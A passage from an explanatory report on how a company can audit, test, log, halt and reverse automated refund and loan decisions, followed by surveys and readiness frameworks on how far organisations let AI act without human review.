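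The shop can't do this for every combination of country, courier and product. If it tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look bad by chance. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that statistical audits of confidence detect only errors connected with the features they examine. An audit that compares countries could easily miss a fault in one courier's dates. The shop might rotate the groups each quarter and always sample some of the refusals with the highest confidence scores.

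### Deciding again without seeing the AI's answer

An auditor who sees "refused, 99% confident" may be swayed by it, as the radiologists and teachers were swayed by wrong advice. Auditors should therefore see the customer's message, the photographs and the records, but not the AI's answer or its confidence, and decide the case as if it were new.

Auditors make mistakes too. If the AI is wrong about 5% of 300 refusals and the auditor is also wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree on about 28 cases, and the auditor will be wrong in half of them. A third person should settle these cases without knowing which answer came from the AI. Without this step, the shop would estimate the AI's error rate at nearly 10%, about twice the true rate.

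Blind re-decision works badly if both the AI and the auditor rely on the same faulty record. An auditor who reads 04/03 the European way will refuse the refund just as the AI did. For perhaps 50 cases in the sample, the auditor should get evidence from outside the system by opening the courier's own tracking page or phoning the customer.

### Planted test cases

The escalation threshold depends on the catch rate and the wrongful reversal rate, and the shop can measure both by planting cases whose correct answers it already knows.

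Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted items for years. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener could work for a whole career without seeing one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a system, required in many countries, that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. It also reports that planted items can themselves help people find rare targets, so the tests may improve screening as well as measure it.

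The refund desk could add 200 planted cases to the 5,000 that its reviewers see each month, which would take an extra 20 hours. The AI's proposed decision would be wrong in half of the planted cases and right in the other half. If reviewers correct 80 of the 100 wrong decisions, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 8 points. If they wrongly reverse 2 of the 100 right ones, the wrongful reversal rate could be between almost zero and 7%, so the shop would need to combine several months of results before relying on it. With five reviewers, each would see only 40 planted cases a month, which is enough for feedback but not for deciding someone's bonus.

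Planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected weapons look unrealistic. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes is practising the wrong skill. Past errors with the names changed are probably the best test cases for the shop. Staff should know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and the software must remove planted cases before it pays anyone.

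The same cases can test the AI. A company that rents its model may not hear about every change to it, and Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that an update can silently alter the model's behaviour. They recommend re-running a fixed set of test cases continuously and after each change to the model or its instructions. The refund desk could run 200 known cases every night, which would take no staff time unless an answer changed.

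### What to log

This design works only if the shop can reconstruct what happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who review a system's overall performance need a record of its actions as well as its predictions. The shop therefore needs to log the email the software sends to refuse a refund, not only the "refund refused" prediction.

| Field | What the shop needs it for |
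|---|---|
| Case number and time of each step | Finding every decision made while a fault was active |
| Copy of the evidence as the AI received it | Deciding the case again, even if the records have since changed |
| Versions of the model, instructions and rules | Linking a rise in errors to a particular update |
| AI's answer, reason and confidence score | Calibrating the scores |
| Route (automatic, escalated, audited or planted) and the rule that chose it | Keeping the samples separate |
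| Reviewer, time spent, first answer and final answer | Measuring catch rates and spotting two-second reviews |
| Payment made and message sent | Knowing what to reverse |
| Later complaint, correction or bank dispute | Learning about errors that the audit missed |

The shop should keep these records for at least as long as a customer can still claim the money, and limit who can read them.

### Limits that stop the system

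A log doesn't stop anything by itself. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and documenting AI systems in use. It found that the tools rarely connect a warning to a person responsible for acting on it, and that few studies had tested them in realistic conditions. The limits below are therefore reasoned guesses, and a real shop would have to adjust them.

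The main limit comes from the monthly audit. Suppose the shop accepts a 2% error rate among refusals, or about six errors in a sample of 300. If it stops automatic refusals whenever auditors find 12 or more errors, it will stop them needlessly in about one month in 50. If the date fault raises the true rate to 5%, it will stop them in about four months in five. Auditors shouldn't wait for the twelfth error if the first five all involve the same courier.

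The shop also needs limits that take effect in less than a month, even if they are cruder. It decides more than 3,000 cases a day, and about 16% of its automatic decisions are normally refusals. If that share reaches 20% in a day, which is far outside what chance would produce, the shop should pause refusals until someone has looked at 30 of them. If a new model version gets known cases wrong that the old one got right, it shouldn't go live until someone understands why.

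Stopping all automated decisions isn't realistic, because deciding all 100,000 cases by hand would take 10,000 hours a month. Even the 15,000 refusals would take 1,500 hours, three times what the reviewers have. The software should therefore be able to stop one courier's cases, one country's cases or all refusals while approvals carry on. During a stop, the shop could pay claims under €30 without further checks and hold the others, telling those customers when they will get an answer.

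Any reviewer should be able to stop a category without asking a manager. A needless stop delays some refunds by a day, while a fault that runs for another month wrongly refuses 475 people. Before the category restarts, someone outside the refund desk, whose budget doesn't depend on the desk's speed, should see the cause, the repair and a run of the known cases without errors. Otherwise a manager with a growing queue can switch the system back on.

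### Reversing the decisions

If a reviewer discovers the date fault after three months, a search of the log can find every refusal that involved the courier since it changed its date format, perhaps 2,000 cases. The shop corrects the dates and decides every case again. About 1,425 deserve a refund, and the rest were late anyway or failed for another reason. An employee checks 100 of the new decisions by hand before the shop refunds the original cards and notifies the customers.

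Some payments will fail because a card has expired, so someone has to follow each one until the money arrives. The shop should rehearse all this once on a copy of its data to find out before an incident whether, for example, the payment system can reopen a closed case.

The shop should keep refused returns until the period for complaints has ended. It can easily refund money, but if the warehouse throws away a rejected parcel after a week, a customer who packed her grandmother's clock by mistake can't get it back.

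## Are organisations ready? Surveys and readiness tests from 2026

The refund desk in the worked example would know its AI's error rate after a month of audits, but few real companies seem to know theirs. Only about a quarter run real-time quality checks on what their AI agents do in live use, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a June survey by the technology news site. Estimates of how many companies let AI act without review range from 7% to 66%, mostly because the surveys asked about different things.

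### Why the surveys disagree

Connext Global (2026) found that 17% of people who use AI at work think reliable AI can run on its own. Roy (2026) of S&P Global's 451 Research reports that 22% of organisations have fully automated "decision optimisation", which means using mathematical models to choose the best action within limits such as a budget. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI* reports that 7% of companies give AI high autonomy in critical workflows. In VentureBeat's June survey, 66% of companies either let AI agents release some software changes without human review or were working towards it.

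| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connext Global | 1,000 US adults who use AI at work | An opinion about what reliable AI looks like | Sells remote staffing, so it gains if companies want human reviewers |
| Roy | Organisations, number not stated | At least one system that decides with little or no routine human involvement | Sells market research |
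| HFS Research | 505 senior executives at very large companies | High autonomy in critical workflows | Its partner, Altimetrik, sells technology services |
| VentureBeat | 157 self-selected people at companies with 100 or more employees | Unreviewed software changes, now (34%) or within a year (33%) | Gains readers from striking results |

People at one company could give all of these answers. For example, an insurer might use AI to draft letters for staff to edit, send incoming mail to the right department, and release small software changes once they pass automated tests. The AI might also recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim, but an employee would always decide. A clerk who corrects the letters all day would tell Connext that AI needs checking. The head of IT would tell VentureBeat that agents release changes without review. An executive would probably tell HFS that AI "automates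 defined tasks with human oversight", which was the most common answer, at 31%.

Surveys can also produce high figures when they ask about AI that only "supports" decisions. Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support decisions, which could mean asking a chatbot to summarise a report before a meeting.

It also matters whether a survey counts companies or uses of AI. If two of a bank's 100 AI systems decide alone, only 2% of its systems are autonomous, but a survey of companies would count the bank as a user of autonomous AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, counted uses and found only 2% fully autonomous, Tech Monitor reported. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance counted firms and found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those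 gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This means about 58% of all the firms surveyed gave AI agents autonomy. AI agents did spread between the two surveys, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is real growth.

VentureBeat's figure for the share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026). Both percentages exclude companies without autonomous agents. Among all 140 August respondents, the share was 47%, which is probably the fairer comparison with June's 66%.

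Plumb thinks the drop reflects a real shift, because it also appeared among the people who make the final decision on buying AI. But a different group of self-selected readers answered each month, and these groups could differ in many ways besides their jobs. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools supposedly rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that fast. Differences in who answered probably explain much of both changes.

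### Trust, practice and reliability

Trust is what people believe about an AI, practice is what an organisation lets it do, and reliability is how consistently it gets things right. Connext's survey mainly measured trust. It found that 17% of respondents thought reliable AI could run on its own, but only 4% said that AI could usually run without much attention in their daily work. HR Dive repeated Connext's headline, which attributes the 17% to US adults in general, but the survey covered only people who use AI at work.

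Roy's 22% describes what organisations do. His article also reports that only 17% of organisations fully trust predictions from their own AI, down from a quarter in 2023. Models improved greatly over those three years, so trust seems a poor guide to how good they are. People may have become more cautious after seeing mistakes, or started giving AI harder work.

When HFS asked executives for the top three ways of building trust in AI, 53% included a human in the loop, but only 18% said that leaders and teams could clearly see how AI reached its decisions. HFS concludes that the loop is "hollow". That may be right, but the survey didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught. Reviewers can also understand a decision and still miss an error in it, as Anthropic found with its permission prompts.

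HFS also reports that only 7% of employees feel in control of AI's role at work, but it asked executives, so the figure reflects what they think their staff feel.

VentureBeat's survey came closer to measuring reliability because it asked about failures. Half of its June respondents said that, in the past year, an agent or AI feature had passed their company's internal tests and then failed in front of a customer. This figure counts companies, not failures, so a company with one failure counts the same as a company with one every day. The 50% is also a share of all respondents, including those whose companies run no such tests. Excluding them, the figure would be about 54% in June and 61% in August, a rise small enough to be chance.

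In the July survey, the share of companies that fully trusted automated tests had nearly tripled from 5% in a month, although the share reporting failures hadn't changed, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Most of the increase came from companies that had not yet had such a failure. Companies that had were more likely to be removing people from the process, perhaps because they already used more agents.

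A high failure count can be a good sign, because careful companies may notice more failures. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of companies had withdrawn an AI agent that dealt with customers. Among those with the most mature governance, the share was 81%, according to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. A company that has never withdrawn an agent may have excellent agents, or it may have errors it hasn't noticed.

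Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* measured reliability by giving AI agents the same tasks repeatedly and checking the results. It tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, and rewording an instruction could change the result.

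A successful demonstration can hide an agent's inconsistency. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is only 17%. A customer service desk needs it to succeed every time, because each attempt handles a different customer's refund. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation that the Princeton researchers found.

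They argue that an AI that helps an employee doesn't need to be as reliable as one that acts alone, and that companies should set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment. Companies can't take the final thresholds from benchmarks, though, because their own cases may be easier or harder than those of a benchmark's imaginary airline.

### What consumers will delegate

EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without intervention, and 11% had let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. EY weighted each market equally, so Denmark counted as much as India, and the 16% isn't a share of the world's population. EY advises companies on adopting AI.

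People were most willing to delegate small tasks to AI. Of those surveyed, 36% would prefer AI to redeem discounts for them automatically, and 34% would let it sort out a customer service or billing problem. The share fell to 14% for investment decisions, and a third wouldn't want AI involved at all. Seven in ten said human oversight remains essential.

EY's results are about decisions people hand over themselves. Someone who lets AI apply a discount code chose the tool and can stop using it, but she hasn't agreed to let an insurer's software refuse her claim. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people accept automated decisions that a company makes about them. They do suggest a new problem for companies, because if a third of customers use AI to dispute a bill and the company's side is automated too, a wrong refusal could pass between the two systems several times before any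 person reads it.

### Working a loan decision through five gates

The simplest readiness test is based on the type of decision. Roy considers automation safe for repetitive, low-risk decisions that are easy to explain and to reverse with a refund. He would keep a person involved wherever a decision affects someone's rights, livelihood or health. Because this rule considers only the type of decision, it can't separate well-tested systems from bad ones. It would have stopped Robodebt, which was repetitive and refundable but affected people's livelihoods. It would also stop IDx-DR, the test for diabetic eye disease, although many of the patients it serves would otherwise have no examination.

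In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a more detailed test, developed at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. A job must pass five gates in sequence. The first requires automation to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four score the loss of unwritten know-how, the organisation's ability to cope when software fails, exposure to regulation, and damage to the trust of customers and staff. Each of these scores runs from 0 to 1, and a job fails the gate if it scores 0.70 or above.

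A job that fails any of the first three gates keeps its human role. If it fails on regulation, the AI acts under human supervision, and if it fails on trust, the AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes every gate must also have a weighted average of the four risk scores below 0.60, a rule meant to catch jobs with several moderate risks.

Suppose a British bank wants to automate loan approvals. The first row of the table uses invented costs, and the last three use the paper's example scores.

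| Gate | What the bank enters | Score | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Net benefit | Cost per application falls from £20 to £8 | 60% | Pass |
| Know-how | Five years' experience, much expert judgement, serious errors | 0.56 | Pass |
| Coping with failure | No manual fallback, one day's tolerance, three dependent systems | 0.61 | Pass |
| Regulation | Credit decision, sensitive data, three audit bodies, past sanctions, mandatory human review | 0.85 | Fail |

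The bank stops there and lets the AI decide under human supervision. But the last score depends heavily on a yes-or-no question about whether regulation requires a human in the loop. Since February 2026, UK law has allowed most such decisions to be solely automated if a person reviews them on request. Analysts might disagree about whether that counts as mandatory review.

If the answer is "no", the regulation score drops to 0.68 and the loan passes. An online lender whose customers don't expect to deal with a person might score about 0.30 on trust. The weighted average is then 0.57, and the verdict changes to full automation with a re-evaluation every quarter. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that the outcomes of their four main examples survive at least a 14% increase in the thresholds. But those examples are internal jobs such as entering invoices, and this loan decision depends on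 a single disputed answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how often two analysts fill in the form the same way.

Part of the scoring also seems backwards. The protocol treats a job as riskier to automate if the people doing it don't detect new threats. If the bank's underwriters were good at spotting new kinds of fraud, the score for coping with failure would fall from 0.61 to 0.44, and replacing them would look safer.

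The more serious gap is that none of the form's 40 fields covers how often the AI is wrong. The bank must say how bad an error would be, but a model that misjudges 2% of applicants and one that misjudges 30% can get identical scores. A bank could include the cost of errors in its net benefit, but the protocol doesn't require this. The bank must also state what it would cost to bring back human oversight, but not whether a rejected applicant can get the decision reversed in time to buy the house.

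The protocol does address a risk that reviews of single decisions miss. It issues a warning if at least 80% of the working time in a process becomes automated, even if each step looked safe by itself. But one step with legally required human involvement cancels the warning, whether or not the person at that step catches any errors.

### What official frameworks require

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. As Rodríguez Arias and colleagues note, it sets no thresholds and doesn't specify whether an organisation should automate. The British bank would still have to choose its own acceptable error rate after working through the whole framework.

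The EU AI Act's conformity assessment does end in a pass or fail. It applies to high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and covers technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after the system goes on sale. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes developers declare that level, which is more than the five gates require, but it sets no minimum figure. In its trial, by contrast, IDx-DR had to meet numerical thresholds fixed in advance.

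There is little evidence that any of these tests predicts which systems will go wrong. The five gates are being validated against past automation decisions, but there are no results yet, and Santander's laboratory set the weights and thresholds by internal consensus. The EU's duties for credit systems don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record of how they work in practice. NIST's framework is hard to validate because it doesn't produce a verdict that could turn out to be wrong.

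Validating the gates will be difficult too. Researchers could score 200 old projects using only what was known at the time, then check whether those marked "automate" caused fewer wrong decisions than the rest. But if a company followed similar reasoning and kept people doing the work, nobody knows how the software would have performed, just as a lender doesn't know whether rejected borrowers would have repaid. The most informative projects would be those that companies automated but the protocol would not have marked "automate".

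### The cost of waiting

A company that waits for a validated test keeps its present errors and delays. In its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the UK government expects AI to bring consumers better fraud detection and faster service. Existing services can be very poor, as auditors found when they telephoned Canada's tax agency. Checking everything by hand also takes a lot of staff time. In Connext's survey, 57% of respondents said that correcting AI output takes at least as long as doing the work themselves.

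HFS argues that the disadvantages of delaying AI adoption compound over time. Among companies with mature AI, 82% reported faster and more accurate decisions, compared with 39% of the least mature. But executives were rating their own companies, and a well-run company may both adopt AI early and make good decisions for reasons other than AI.

The harm caused by delay is a good reason not to wait for years, but a weak reason to skip a short test. Suppose the bank's staff decide 1,000 loan applications a month and get 6% wrong. If the new software would get 4% wrong, each month of waiting causes 20 avoidable errors. If it would get 12% wrong, using it would add 60 errors a month, or 360 if nobody noticed for six months.

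The bank could spend two weeks testing the software on 300 recent applications for which its best underwriters had already worked out the correct answers. Good software would make about 12 mistakes and bad software about 36, so the bank would rarely mistake one for the other. The two weeks of testing would lead to 10 extra errors if the software is good, but prevent 360 if it is bad. The test is therefore worth doing if the bank thinks there is at least a 3% chance that the software is bad.

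Two weeks is too short to show whether borrowers will repay over three years. To find out, the bank has to start lending on the software's advice. It can limit the damage by automating only approvals of small loans at first and leaving refusals to its underwriters.
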